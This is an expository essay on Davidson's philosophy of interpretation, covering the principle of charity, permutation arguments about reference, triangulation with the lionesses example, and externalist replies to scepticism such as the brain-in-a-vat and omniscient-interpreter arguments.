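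Nobody could carry out such a search. Siantonas (2023), in *Knowledge and Content*, reads it as a vivid way of asking what *makes* a name refer to one person and not another. He also notes that Wilson's rule depends only on whether the sentences are true. If Charles had memorised eight sentences about Caesar as a boy, half of them false, and happened to forget most of the false ones, the rule would treat him exactly like a historian.

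Quine cited Wilson in *Word and Object* but wanted a more modest principle. If a translation has people accepting obvious falsehoods, the linguist should suspect the translation. Siantonas compares this with Hume's argument that a false report of a miracle is always more likely than the miracle. Quine likewise thinks a bad translation is more likely than a whole community making elementary mistakes in logic.

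Quine later put his advice as "Save the obvious". Jackman (2003) points out in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief* that this protects only the sentences that nearly everybody accepts without hesitation. Wilson's rule counts whatever the speaker says, however obscure, so it could interpret an obviously true sentence as false if that made enough obscure ones true.

Davidson relied on the principle much more than Wilson or Quine did. Wilson used it for a single name, and Quine used it mainly to check translations that the linguist had reached by other means. Davidson's interpreter uses it from the start and for every word.

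### Consistency and truth

Davidson later divided charity into two principles, which Amoretti and colleagues describe. The principle of coherence requires the interpreter to find the speaker largely rational, and the principle of correspondence requires her to find the speaker's beliefs largely true. She judges both rationality and truth by her own standards, since she has no others. A speaker can do well on one principle and badly on the other. Someone who thinks the earth is a disc and refuses to sail near the edge is consistent but wrong. Someone who trusts two railway timetables that disagree about one train may have one contradiction among hundreds of true beliefs.

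Jackman thinks Davidson should have separated the assumption of truth more sharply from assumptions about rationality. The assumption of truth helps the interpreter get from a sentence the speaker accepts to what it means. Assumptions about rationality also bear on which sentences the speaker accepts. For example, an interpreter may doubt that someone who has just accepted two sentences can seriously accept a third that conflicts with them.

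Davidson makes charity a condition of belief because of how beliefs get their content. He argues that nobody can think a piece of ice is melting without having many true beliefs about ice, such as that it is cold and solid and has something to do with water. Likewise, a belief would hardly count as the belief that it is about to rain if it did not tend to make a person who wants to stay dry pick up an umbrella. Without enough of these connections, nothing makes the belief about ice or rain in particular. So an interpreter who finds only falsehood and confusion has no grounds for ascribing any beliefs to the speaker, even foolish ones. Since Davidson holds that a well-placed interpreter could find any belief a speaker has, he concludes that this speaker has none.

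That last step is open to dispute. According to Siantonas, Colin McGinn concludes that a person who systematically distrusts his own experience might exist even though nobody could interpret him. It is also unclear how many truths a believer needs, and which ones. Davidson once doubted whether anyone had ever believed that the earth was flat, because a person so wrong about the earth might not be thinking about the earth. Siantonas answers that Aristotle named and argued against philosophers who believed exactly that, and that they had no compelling evidence to the contrary. The ice example makes it plausible that a belief needs *some* true beliefs around it, but doesn't show that these must include whatever a modern interpreter finds most basic.

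### Which mistakes to ascribe

In his 1973 essay, Davidson wrote of both maximising and optimising agreement between speaker and interpreter, and he came to prefer optimising. One problem with maximising agreement is that beliefs can't be counted. Jackman gives the example of someone who thinks John has exactly three dogs. This person is also committed to thinking that John has more than one dog, more than two, fewer than four, fewer than five, and so on indefinitely.

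Some mistakes are also much easier to explain than others. Davidson describes coming home one warm afternoon to his attached house in Princeton, walking through an open door and finding his neighbour's wife inside, which was not unusual. When she offered him a drink, he thought it was kind of her to do so in his own house. He noticed that the furniture had been moved and that there seemed to be more of it, and assumed his wife was responsible. Then he realized that the room was a mirror image of his own and that he was next door. An interpreter does better to attribute this easily explained mistake to him than to make more of his remarks true by taking "my house" to mean the house next door.

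Jonathan Ellis explains in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* that the interpreter needs the concept of belief to account for mistakes like this. While she and the speaker agree, she can relate the sentences he accepts directly to the facts. She has to distinguish his beliefs from the facts only when he gets something wrong.

If the aim is to ascribe explicable mistakes, perhaps the interpreter shouldn't start by assuming that the speaker's beliefs are true. Richard Grandy proposed in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973) that she follow a principle of humanity and ascribe the beliefs and desires that we would have in the speaker's place. For Grandy, the main purpose of translation is to predict what people will do, and we predict it by using ourselves as a model.

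Siantonas retells the case that Grandy used to separate the two rules. Paul arrives at a party, looks at a man with a martini glass, and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." That man is not a philosopher, but a philosopher is drinking a martini out of sight in the garden. An interpreter who maximises truth would take Paul to be talking about the man in the garden, since that makes his statement true. But Paul doesn't know that this man is there. In his place, we would have been talking about the man in front of us, and we might well have taken him for a philosopher too. An interpreter who follows the principle of humanity therefore ascribes to Paul a false belief about the man he can see, which is surely right.

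Misleading evidence can cause the same trouble for the meaning of a word. Jackman considers a pedestrian who says "It is raining" when an air conditioner drips on his head. If the interpreter only tries to make as many of his statements true as possible, she should take his word "rain" to cover the drips. If she asks what she would have said in his place, she will conclude that he means rain and has made a natural mistake. Jackman thinks a rule based on truth can lead to the same interpretation if the interpreter considers all the speaker's words together and gives most weight to the statements he would be slowest to give up. A pedestrian who looks up and sees the air conditioner will presumably take back "It is raining" before he gives up the idea that rain falls from clouds.

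Davidson's later position is close to Grandy's. In a 1982 essay, he says that the interpreter begins by assuming that the speaker is "much like ourselves" and departs from this as the evidence accumulates. Grandy's principle of humanity can still favor a different interpretation from the principle of coherence, because it also ascribes our failings to the speaker. If most of us would expect red after a long run of black at roulette, then under humanity we should ascribe that expectation to the gambler at the next table, while under coherence ascribing it counts against the interpretation. Humanity is also less helpful with a creature whose senses and needs are very different from ours, since it is hard to say what we would believe in its place.

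McGinn went further in *Charity, Interpretation, and Belief* (1977), arguing that the interpreter need not assume that relational beliefs are true. These are beliefs about a particular thing, however the believer thinks of it. An interpreter can tell what such a belief is about from the believer's dealings with the thing, and then find that the belief is false. The philosophers Aristotle criticised lived on the earth and argued about its shape, and that seems enough to make their belief one about the earth.

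But the interpreter still has to know that their word meant "flat", and their contact with the earth can't show this. The natural evidence is that they also applied the word to table tops and calm water, but using that evidence means assuming that they were usually right about table tops. McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, argued that interpreters can do without charity here too, if they first work out what the speaker experiences. This method drops the assumption that most of the speaker's beliefs are true, but it still makes the charitable assumption that speakers generally trust their experience.

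### Can charity allow for irrational people?

People miss the consequences of what they believe, contradict themselves and act against their own better judgment. Many critics have thought that this refutes the principle of charity. Davidson agreed that people are often irrational, and wrote several essays on how that is possible, but he understood irrationality as a departure from a person's own standards. A man who is sure that his lottery ticket will win is not irrational if he thinks he has inside information. He becomes irrational when he is sure of winning while also believing that the ticket has only one chance in many and that his confidence should match the odds. So calling him irrational assumes that he has many sensible beliefs about lotteries.

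Davidson lets an interpreter ascribe only some kinds of contradiction. A man may believe that he is bald and also believe that he is not bald, if he never puts the two beliefs together. But if an interpreter ascribes to him the single belief that he is both bald and not bald, Davidson thinks the interpreter has made a mistake. To explain how someone can keep the two beliefs apart, he borrows Freud's idea that a mind has partly independent divisions. The beliefs and desires within each division are orderly enough for ordinary explanations to work, and irrationality arises between divisions.

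Someone might also reject the standards themselves. Davidson imagines a person choosing among three houses, who prefers a large one at $1,000 a month to a medium one at $800, the medium one to a small one at $600, and the small one to the large one. These preferences are irrational by the standards of decision theory. The person replies that he would take the large house if all three were on offer, and that he prefers the small one to the large one only when the medium one is unavailable. Davidson admits that he might have trouble explaining what is wrong with this. He answers that he should never have asked the man to accept the principles of decision theory, because anybody who has beliefs and desires already follows them for the most part, and he adds that this is not an empirical question. This answer is only as strong as the argument about ice and umbrellas, which supports some consistency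 much better than it supports decision theory in particular.

Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, uses Freud to argue against Davidson's view that having beliefs and desires requires rationality. A module is roughly a part of the mind with its own separable function. Gibson describes one modelled on the id, Freud's name for the part of the personality that produces our most primitive wishes. In this module, a wish brings about its own imagined fulfilment, regardless of the evidence. If such a module is scientifically possible and its states are genuine beliefs and desires, then rationality is not a condition of having them, whether or not Freud's theory is true. Davidson could answer that states so unresponsive to evidence are not beliefs. But this would protect the principle of charity by deciding in advance what counts as a belief, and a psychologist who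 finds the module useful for explaining behaviour has little reason to accept that answer.

### Shadows and thermometers

Even a perfectly charitable interpreter would have more than one theory to choose from. Davidson argued for this in *The Inscrutability of Reference* (1979) with an example that assumes that everything has exactly one shadow. Take the small French theory with "Marie", "Jean", "dort" and "aime", and change its axioms as follows:

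- "Marie" refers to Mary's shadow, and "Jean" refers to John's shadow.
- A name followed by "dort" is true if and only if the thing named is the shadow of someone who is sleeping.
- A name followed by "aime" and another name is true if and only if the first thing named is the shadow of someone who loves the person whose shadow the second thing is.

"Marie dort" is now true if and only if Mary's shadow is the shadow of someone who is sleeping. Mary's shadow belongs only to her, so the sentence is true exactly when Mary is sleeping. The changes to the name and the predicate cancel out. They also cancel out in "Jean aime Marie", and the axiom for negation needs no change because it deals only with whole sentences. Every sentence keeps its truth value, so a speaker who is right according to the old theory is also right according to the new one.

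The same argument works if we replace shadows with any rule *f* that pairs each thing with one thing of its own. If a name used to refer to *a*, let it refer to *f*(*a*), and if a predicate used to apply to *x*, let it apply to *f*(*x*). Then the predicate now applies to *f*(*a*) if and only if it used to apply to *a*. The pairing must be one-to-one because if Mary and John shared a shadow, "Marie dort" would come out true when only John was asleep. Wilson avoided this problem by taking "conquered Gaul" as already understood. If the predicates can be reinterpreted too, Caesar's shadow satisfies four of Charles's five statements, just as Caesar does.

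Davidson did not find this alarming, and compared it to measuring temperature. The same afternoon is 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and neither number is more correct than the other. The features that matter are common to both scales. For example, a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals a rise from 20 to 30, and in Fahrenheit both rises are 18 degrees. Davidson thought that theories assigning different objects to a speaker's words can similarly record the same facts about the speaker, and that there is no further fact about which assignment is correct.

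The comparison is awkward because a temperature of 68 means nothing until somebody names a scale, but people who talk about Mary do not seem to choose between her and her shadow first. John Searle (1987) objected that each of us knows in our own case that we mean one and not the other, and he concluded that Davidson's whole method should be rejected. Robert Williams, in *The Price of Inscrutability*, follows similar arguments to the conclusion that nothing settles whether "London" refers to London or to Sydney. He argues against accepting this conclusion, because the same reasoning would let the reference of a name shift from one moment to the next. Nobody could then safely draw a conclusion from two premises about "London", since the name might have changed its reference between them.

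Jackman (1996), in *Radical Interpretation and the Permutation Principle*, accepts Davidson's general method but denies that all these theories are equally good. The interpreter also uses a theory of truth to explain what people think and do, so the theory has to do more than get the truth values of sentences right. Jackman imagines a distant duplicate of our universe, in which every object here has an exact counterpart. A man walks into a room, sees a cat on a mat and says so. An interpreter could take him to be talking about the duplicate cat, and his statement would still be true. But on that interpretation, he formed a belief about a cat in another universe by looking at the one in the room, and no theory of vision explains how that could happen.

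Davidson's reply to this appeal to causes was that the interpreter can reinterpret the word "causes" along with all the others. Jackman answers that a reinterpretation is acceptable only if the speaker still makes sense under it, and that the man who sees the duplicate cat does not. The shadow theory is less bizarre, since shadows are at least in the same place as the things that cast them, but it too takes people to be talking about something other than what they mainly respond to. Jackman also points out that Davidson's own later work ties words to the world through causes, so that if somebody accepts a sentence when and only when the moon is in sight, the sentence is probably about the moon. An interpreter who follows this rule already has a reason to take a speaker to be talking about Mary rather than her shadow.

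## Why does Davidson begin with causes in the shared environment?

Davidson connected the meanings of simple sentences with their causes from his earliest essays on interpretation, but he first defended the connection at length in *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983; reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, 2001). He argues there that the cause of a simple belief is what the belief is about, not just a clue to it.

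### The argument of 1983

The essay gives the argument in pieces. Put in order, it goes roughly like this:

1. An interpreter can find out what causes a speaker to accept a sentence without knowing what the sentence means or what the speaker believes.
2. She can't first identify the speaker's beliefs and then look for their causes, because she can only distinguish his beliefs in any detail by interpreting his sentences.
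3. So if he regularly accepts a sentence in conditions that she can recognise, she must take those conditions to be what makes the sentence true, and what the belief he expresses is about.
4. Whatever a fully informed interpreter could learn about what a speaker means and believes is all there is to learn.
5. Therefore, in the most basic cases, the object of a belief is its cause.

In a later essay Davidson gives an example that fits step 3. A speaker says "raton" whenever a mouse appears nearby in good light, and less reliably when the light is poor or his attention wanders. Without strong evidence to the contrary, a competent interpreter will conclude that he believes a mouse is there and is saying so. She may be wrong. If squirrels also make him say "raton", mice are not the regular cause. And if he says it of a well-made mechanical mouse, she has to show him the mechanism and see whether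 he takes the word back.

The conclusion applies directly only to beliefs as simple as this one. Somebody may know roughly what guanacos are, and that they are not llamas, and still say "That's a guanaco" whenever he sees a llama. Llamas cause his belief, but the belief is about guanacos, because his word gets its meaning from its connections with other words, such as "camel" and "domesticated". Davidson thinks these connections must eventually lead back to words the speaker learned from direct contact with things.

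Steps 1 to 3 support only the evidential claim, that an interpreter has to start with evidence from the surroundings. (Even that evidence may not be enough. *Meaning, Truth and Interpretation* argues that the data Davidson allows the radical interpreter are too limited for the goal he sets.) The constitutive claim, that a belief's cause helps make it the belief it is, depends on the disputed premise in step 4.

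In *Externalisms*, Davidson gives another argument for the constitutive claim, starting from learners instead of interpreters. A teacher who points at a cow and says "cow" may think she is passing on a meaning the word already has. But for the child, the word is only a sound until the first examples give it a meaning. The child can't be wrong about those examples, because the word doesn't yet have a meaning for the child to misapply. This holds even if the teacher has mistaken fake cows for real ones, in which case the child's word covers the fakes, whatever other people mean by it.

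Sosa (2003), in *Davidson's Epistemology*, questions whether a word or concept has to come from contact with examples. To have the concept of fire, a person may only need a disposition to think or say "Fire!" when there is a fire and not otherwise. Most people presumably acquired this disposition by encountering fires, but someone might be born with it. Davidson partly conceded the point, saying in a passage Sosa quotes that the case for his view seems to depend in part on "a view of the way people are". Still, even an inborn disposition to say "Fire!" in front of fires is a disposition to respond to fires. Sosa's objection therefore counts against the claim that a thinker must have encountered the things he thinks about, but his thoughts could still be about whatever would prompt them.

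### Rabbits or nerve endings?

When a rabbit runs past and a speaker accepts "Gavagai", the rabbit is a distal cause of his acceptance, outside his body, and the stimulation of his eyes is a proximal cause. In *Word and Object* Quine based translation on the proximal cause, since he required a correct translation to match the speaker's stimulus meanings with the linguist's. Davidson based interpretation on the distal cause, the rabbit. He says he had done so since the 1960s but emphasised the difference only in 1983.

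Quine's choice of stimulations has an advantage, because the same rabbit may cause different beliefs in two people, for example if one of them sees only a brown blur. Davidson admits this, but doubts that identical stimulations would lead one speaker to accept "Gavagai" when another accepts "Rabbit" much more often than rabbits do.

Davidson's main complaint against the proximal view was that it invites scepticism, because a person's stimulations could stay the same while the world was very different. In a 1990 paper, summarised by Greimann (2005), he argued that if sensory impressions settled what sentences mean, a linguist could interpret a speaker correctly and still find him massively mistaken about the world.

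*Externalisms* makes the simpler objection that no translator knows what patterns of stimulation occur at another person's nerve endings, or even at her own. She goes by what she sees around her and assumes the speaker sees too. Davidson therefore finds two views in Quine. Quine's theory of knowledge starts from stimulations private to each person, while his linguist works from rabbits that everybody can see. Vilardo (2025), in *Between the Proximal and the Distal*, likewise finds externalist steps in *Word and Object*, although she describes Quine's theory of knowledge as internalist.

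The point about translators is hard to dispute, but it supports only the evidential claim. Someone who holds the proximal view can accept that a rabbit's presence is good evidence of rabbit-like stimulation and still deny that the speaker's sentence gets its meaning from the rabbit.

Quine himself came to see a problem with comparing stimulations. He had defined them by which sensory receptors are triggered, and no two people share receptors or even have them laid out in the same way. So a speaker's stimulations can't match a linguist's, even when both are looking at the same rabbit. In the 1990s Quine proposed a different explanation of how people come to agree. Each person has standards of similarity for their own stimulations. Two glimpses of a rabbit count as similar for me if I tend to respond to them in the same way. Your receptors needn't resemble mine, as long as scenes that are similar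 by my standards are usually similar by yours. Quine called this a "preestablished harmony" and explained it by natural selection, which gave people similar ways of sorting what they perceive. Kemp (2017), in *'Let the ideas fall where they may'*, discusses this harmony in connection with the view that meaning is public, which Quine had seemed to favour since he opened *Word and Object* by calling language "a social art".

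Quine's translator could now go by the scene that she and the speaker both witness, without comparing their nerves. Davidson welcomed this as close to his own account of interpretation. But he thought Quine's theory of knowledge was still individualistic, because it allowed that a person could in principle come to understand the world alone. Davidson had come to think this was impossible because of a problem with causes that Quine had pointed out to him.

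### Which cause is the object?

The rabbit is only one of many distal causes of the speaker's belief, so choosing a distal cause does not pick out the rabbit. Earlier causes include the sunlight that fell on the rabbit and the mating of its parents. The philosopher Tyler Burge holds that the content of a perceptual belief depends on what normally causes it. Davidson agrees, but points out that "the normal cause" could be anything from the stimulation of nerve endings to the big bang.

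Davidson originally held that a simple sentence is about whatever cause is common to the many occasions on which one speaker accepts it. Quine objected in conversation that this assumes we already know which causes to group together. Rabbits have something in common, but so do the patterns of light they send to the eye, so repetition doesn't settle which of the two the sentence is about.

In *The Second Person* (1992), Davidson illustrates the difficulty with the example of a dog that salivates when a bell rings. We say that the dog is responding to the bell. But it would also salivate if something else made the air near its ears vibrate in the same way, or if an experimenter activated the right nerves directly. These causes are more reliable than the bell, because less can go wrong between them and the response. We pick the bell because we find it natural to group one ringing with another,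 and one bout of salivation with another. We could hardly say what the patterns of vibration have in common, except that they are the ones ringing bells produce.

Burge suggested that choosing an intermediate cause, such as light striking the retina, would make the content of a belief too complicated to describe. Davidson asks for whom it would be too complicated. Classifying by causes in the shared environment is simple for us because of how we evolved, so the classification seems to reflect the observer at least as much as the dog.

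The cause of a belief is also unclear in what Davidson calls its width, meaning how much of the total cause is relevant to the belief's content. The cow causes my belief that there is a cow in front of me, but so do the daylight and my having turned my head. Even if we consider only the cow, I might be responding to it as a cow, as an animal or as something brown. Davidson has a similar doubt about Putnam's Twin Earth. He agrees that what usually causes a person to say "water" determines what the word means, but he does not see why the relevant similarity between liquids must be in their chemical structure.

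### Two lionesses and a gazelle

Davidson's solution starts from an analogy with surveying. If he were bolted to the earth, he writes, he could tell the direction of many objects but not their distance. Someone who can move can look at an object from two places and locate it where the two lines of sight cross. Davidson calls his version triangulation, and in it a second creature provides the second viewpoint.

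*Externalisms* builds up the idea in stages. Suppose you watch a lioness stalk a gazelle. When the gazelle swerves, she changes course to cut it off. You naturally say that she is responding to the gazelle rather than to the light entering her eyes, but so far your only reason is that the gazelle is what catches *your* attention.

A second lioness now joins the hunt. You notice that the two change course at the same times and places, and ask what causes both to do so. You can pick out the gazelle as their common cause, because different light reaches each lioness and each has her own retinal images and brain activity. If one of them responds differently for once, you can say that she has made a mistake. You still depend on your own sense of which responses are alike.

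Finally, the lionesses cooperate to corner the gazelle, each watching how the other reacts to the gazelle's movements. Each responds to the gazelle herself and can also connect the other's behaviour with it, so the lionesses can now make the comparison that you were making from outside.

The second lioness gives an observer better evidence of what the first is responding to. But Davidson says his point isn't about verification. He claims that without a second creature there is *no answer* to the question of what the first is responding to. This constitutive claim is much harder to establish, because an observer's difficulty in choosing between the gazelle and the light doesn't by itself show that nothing about the lioness settles the choice. She keeps pursuing the gazelle when it passes into shadow and the light reaching her eyes changes, which seems to count in favour of the gazelle.

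In *Davidson's Holism*, Malpas sees triangulation as a development of the principle of charity. The connection is easy to see in the principle of correspondence, under which the interpreter already assumes that the speaker is responding to the same things she would respond to. Triangulation adds that the speaker must also be responding to the interpreter.

Burge also holds that other people help determine what a person thinks. He argues that the meaning of someone's words depends partly on how the community uses them, even if that person is mistaken about the usage. Davidson rejects this because he thinks we understand people best by taking their words as they intended us to. The two creatures in his triangle needn't use the same words. Davidson's mother, for example, kept a record of the language he spoke at three. Nobody else in the family spoke it, but by her account they understood each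 other.

### Room for error

Davidson also uses the triangle to explain how a creature can make a mistake. A creature that responds to real and fake cows alike may have mistaken the fakes for cows, or it may be sorting things into a broader class. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke tentatively draws a social answer from Wittgenstein. On this view, a child has mastered the word "table" if he says it when adults would, and he is wrong when he departs from their usage.

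Davidson thinks Kripke's answer is on the right track but incomplete. All the sunflowers in a field turn together to face the sun, but this does not mean they are following a rule. If one turned the other way, it would differ from the rest, but it could not *think* it had made a mistake. Kripke's answer also does not explain why anyone ought to do as others do. People punished by a crowd for saying "table" at the wrong moment may learn to avoid punishment without getting the idea that they had said something false.

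The sunflowers lack awareness of each other's responses. Suppose two creatures often see cows together, and one of them says "Cow" and the other says "Vache". Each comes to associate the other's sound with cows. Now the first says "Cow" in front of a fake, and the second, who has a better view, says nothing. The second has learned to expect a cow on hearing "Cow", and there isn't one. Davidson thinks failed expectations like this make the idea of error possible. They don't show which of the two is right, and he doesn't claim that the majority always is.

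He also denies that failed expectations are enough for thought. Some monkeys give different calls for eagles, snakes and lions, and those that hear a call hide, run or climb a tree accordingly, often without having seen the predator. An African bird leads people to beehives and shares the honey after they break the hives open. Davidson sees no reason to think that these animals have any idea that a belief can be false, so he does not credit them with beliefs. He says much the same of machines that can tell shapes and colours apart.

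Davidson gives his reason for this strict standard in *Rational Animals* (1982), where he discusses surprise. Suppose I believe there is a coin in my pocket, then find the pocket empty. To be surprised, and not just startled, I must realise that what I believed was false, which is a belief about a belief. Davidson argues that any creature with beliefs must be capable of surprise, and so must have the concept of a belief that can be true or false. He then argues that this concept comes from talking to others, since people can disagree only if they are talking about a world they share. But he admits that he does not know how to prove that the concept could not come from anywhere else, and he offers the analogy with surveying instead.

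### Objections to the triangle

The behaviour of two observers can have many causes in common, unlike two straight lines, which cross only once. If we trace both lionesses' behaviour back to the gazelle, everything that caused the gazelle is a common cause too. Some of these causes are easy to exclude. The big bang is as much a cause of what the lionesses do when there is no gazelle, so it can't explain why they behave differently when there is one. The gazelle's birth is harder to exclude, because whenever there is a gazelle, there was also a birth. We could add a rule that picks the nearest shared cause, but it would not tell us whether the lionesses were responding to the gazelle, its movement or simply meat.

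Davidson answers that the relevant aspect is the one that typically causes similar responses, and that responses are similar if other creatures find them similar. But this raises the same question about those creatures. If one lioness treats two of her companion's movements as alike, we still need to know in what respect she finds them alike.

Claudine Verheggen, who defends triangulation in *Donald Davidson's Triangulation Argument* (2016), written with Robert Myers, accepts that creatures without language could not resolve this. In her view, creatures have to determine for themselves what they are responding to, and only creatures that talk to each other can do so. For example, two people who disagree over whether "cow" applies to a wooden model can settle the matter, and in doing so they decide which features count in applying the word.

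But people who argue about wooden cows already have thoughts about cows, so triangulation seems to presuppose the thoughts it was meant to explain. Davidson largely agrees. He asks what must be added to the triangle to produce thought, answers "linguistic communication", and calls this answer unhelpful, since whatever has language already has thoughts. He didn't expect to explain thought in terms of anything simpler. Verheggen likewise presents the argument as an account of what thinkers must be like, which need not explain how creatures without thoughts could acquire them. This is a fair reply to the charge of circularity. However, the example of the lionesses no longer gives much support to the constitutive claim, because on Verheggen's version the way they hunt does not settle what either of them is responding to.

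The other difficulty is that a creature on its own seems able to think. In *Rational Animals*, Davidson discusses a story by the philosopher Donald Weiss about Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet who hatches on Earth and never meets another creature, though people watch him through one-way mirrors. Arthur heats a piece of metal, tries to hammer it flat and fails. He tries again more carefully, paces, and sits staring ahead for fifteen minutes. Then he leaps up, builds a much bigger fire, reheats the metal and succeeds. Weiss concludes that Arthur has been reflecting on his own beliefs.

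Davidson agrees that if Arthur is surprised, he has beliefs. But he thinks Weiss's description assumes what it is supposed to prove, and he holds that someone who had never communicated with anybody could not mean anything by the sounds he made. Verheggen defends this position by arguing that someone who has always been alone has nothing independent of his own reactions to check them against, so whatever seems right to him will be right.

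Yet Arthur's first reaction to the metal did fail, and the metal stopped him with nobody there to disagree. Davidson himself says that one sign of understanding the difference between being right and following the crowd is a willingness to change one's mind to fit further observations better, which Arthur appears to do. The analogy with surveying also works against Davidson, because a surveyor can work out alone how far away a tree is by sighting it from two places. Similarly, a solitary lioness who sees, smells and finally bites a gazelle has more than one line leading to it.

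## If beliefs are about their usual causes, can a thinker be wrong about nearly everything?

If a simple belief is about whatever usually causes it, then that thing is usually present when someone forms the belief, and the belief is usually true. Davidson concluded from this in 1983 that belief is "in its nature veridical", meaning that any one of a person's beliefs may be false, but they can't nearly all be false. He was answering the sceptic, who asks why all our beliefs couldn't fit together and still be wrong about the world.

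Reynolds (1993), in *Skeptical hypotheses and ‘omniscient’ interpreters*, makes the same point about clouds that Davidson made about ice. Someone who was massively wrong about clouds would have to deny commonplaces, such as that clouds bring rain and appear in the sky, and then his beliefs would hardly be about clouds.

The sceptic can accept this, because a set of beliefs can include all these commonplaces and still be false if there are no clouds. An interpreter who finds the speaker largely right doesn't refute the sceptic either, since she judges by her own beliefs and the two might share errors.

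### The omniscient interpreter

In *The Method of Truth in Metaphysics* (1977), Davidson tried to exclude shared error by imagining an interpreter who makes no mistakes. The argument has five steps:

1. There could be an interpreter who knows everything about the world, including what would cause a speaker to accept any given sentence.
2. She interprets as everybody does, on the basis of her own beliefs, so she can understand the speaker only if she finds that they agree about most things.
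3. All her beliefs are true.
4. So most of the speaker's beliefs are true.
5. The same goes for any speaker, so nobody can be massively mistaken.

According to Reynolds, Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton objected that this shows only what would be true if such an interpreter existed. A world with an omniscient being might be very different from ours, and a person's beliefs might be true there but false here. Similarly, if a fire inspector were in the building, the exits would be clear, but perhaps only because the staff clear them for inspections.

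Reynolds restates the argument to avoid this objection. He assumes that for any possible world with a believer in it, there is a second possible world that matches it in every fact that can be stated without mentioning what anybody thinks or means, apart from whatever it takes to add an unobtrusive omniscient interpreter. In the second world, the interpreter agrees with the believer about most things, so the believer's beliefs there are mostly true. The two worlds are otherwise alike, so the believer's beliefs must be mostly true in the first world too. *On the Conceivability of an Omniscient Interpreter* (2009) also defends Davidson against the charge that he assumed such an interpreter actually exists.

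Step 2 seems more doubtful. An ordinary interpreter must start from what she and the speaker can both see, because she has little other evidence. An omniscient one also knows the state of every nerve in his head, so perhaps she needn't look for agreement at all. *On the Conceivability of an Omniscient Interpreter* says the argument seems implausible because it assumes she would use the same methods as a human being. Reynolds replies that even an omniscient interpreter would have to take the speaker's perceptual beliefs to be about the things that cause them.

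But if that is right, the argument rests on the claim about causes alone, and the interpreter's omniscience adds nothing. Davidson came to agree. In a 1999 reply that Sosa quotes, he regretted such "sorties into science fiction" and said that if the case could be made with an omniscient interpreter, it could be made without one, "and better". Brons (2016), in *Putnam and Davidson on Coherence, Truth, and Justification*, points out that Davidson had a second, more important argument, from causes.

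### A brain and a computer

Davidson objected in 1983 that Quine's proximal view invites scepticism. His example was a brain in a vat, which receives the same stimulations as our brains do but in a very different world. The case looks different if beliefs are about their distal causes.

Suppose a brain has lived in a tank since birth, and a computer supplies all its nerve signals. Whenever the program enters a certain state, call it T, the brain receives the signals that the sight of a tree would produce, and it accepts the sentence "There's a tree". The computer also registers the brain's outgoing signals, so an interpreter in the laboratory can read its verdicts. She looks for whatever regularly prompts this one. It can't be trees, since no tree has ever affected the brain. The brain accepts the sentence when the program is in state T and rejects it otherwise, so she writes:

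"There's a tree", in the brain's language, is true if and only if the computer is in state T.

On this interpretation the brain is usually right. The interpreter will take "The tree is taller than the bush" to report some relation between two states of the program, and "Trees have leaves" will be true if state T always comes with the state that prompts "leaf". The brain can still make mistakes. If a power surge sent it tree signals while the program was in some other state, the brain would falsely believe that there was a tree, in its sense of "tree".

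A second interpreter interprets the brain by what is inside it. Its visual experiences, or its patterns of neural activity, are just like those of a person looking at an oak, so she concludes that it believes there is a tree in front of it. There is no tree, street or garden there, so she finds the brain wrong about nearly everything. Even if the two interpreters agree on every physical fact about the brain and the computer, they disagree about which of these facts determine what the brain's beliefs are about.

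Reynolds tries to settle this with a more elaborate case. Aliens raise copies of human beings from embryonic cells and suspend each of them in empty space, thousands of miles from any ordinary object. The aliens' equipment sends the right light into their eyes and puts food in their throats when they go through the motions of eating. An onlooker would see a woman act as if she were putting on make-up, saying goodbye to someone and driving away, with no make-up, person or car there. Reynolds thinks she is not deluded, even though she seems to be, because she has spent years adjusting to what the equipment does. If she doesn't "eat" she goes hungry, and if she doesn't step out of the path of the "car" she gets hurt. Her success does show that her beliefs keep track of something real, but it doesn't settle whether she is deluded, because a false belief that a car was coming would get her out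 of the way just as well.

If belief requires triangulation, a lone brain connected to a computer has no beliefs, true or false. It would need someone to talk to, perhaps a second brain connected to the same program.

Even if the brain's beliefs are mostly true, the sceptic may be unsatisfied, because the brain can't tell from the inside whether it has lived among trees or among states of a program. If externalism is true, I can be confident that what I call trees exist, but I may seem to no longer know what that belief is about. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), Davidson describes this worry as a "transposed image of Cartesian skepticism", in which people are mostly right about the world but easily wrong about what they think.

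He replies that sunburn is a condition of the skin, even though a burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it. Likewise, a belief can be a state of the brain even if something outside the brain helps determine which belief it is. A speaker also can't generally misapply her own words, because they mean whatever she regularly applies them to. When the brain says "I believe there's a tree", it reports its own belief correctly, since "tree" means the same in the report as in the belief.

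This reply explains how the brain can know what it thinks, but not how it could find out which kind of life it has had. Thomas Nagel was astonished that reasoning alone could show our picture of the world to be largely true. In another reply that Sosa quotes, Davidson answered that the reasoning also needs the empirical premise that he has just the beliefs he has, and that this is not a small premise. It is a very large one for the brain in the tank, because having beliefs about trees would already require a history with trees.

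### A brain removed last night

Now suppose the brain belonged to a woman who had lived an ordinary life for thirty years. Surgeons removed it last night and connected it to the computer before she woke. This morning state T prompts her to accept "There's a tree". Her belief is about trees and is false if its content depends on the causes that gave her words their meaning, but it is about state T and is true if its content depends only on this morning's causes.

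Davidson's remarks about Twin Earth support the view that past causes determine what a belief is about. He says that if two people from Earth and Twin Earth switched planets, each would be wrong to say "Here's a glass of water". On that view, the woman is wrong about nearly everything she seems to see this morning, but she is right that trees have leaves and about where she went to school.

Sosa uses a similar case against Davidson, in which demonic controllers take over a victim's brain by wireless while he sleeps. Nearly all the victim's beliefs about his present surroundings are then false. Davidson's argument does not exclude this. He had already conceded that any particular belief or set of beliefs about the world around us may be false, and claimed only that our *general* picture of the world can't be mistaken. That is still a substantial claim, but it doesn't assure the woman that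 there is a cup in front of her.

Davidson's principle also leaves open how long her sentence "There's a tree" remains about trees. If her brain stays in the tank for another sixty years, state T will have prompted that sentence for twice as long as trees did. By then the sentence will presumably be about state T, so at some point her false belief will have become true without her noticing anything or changing her mind.

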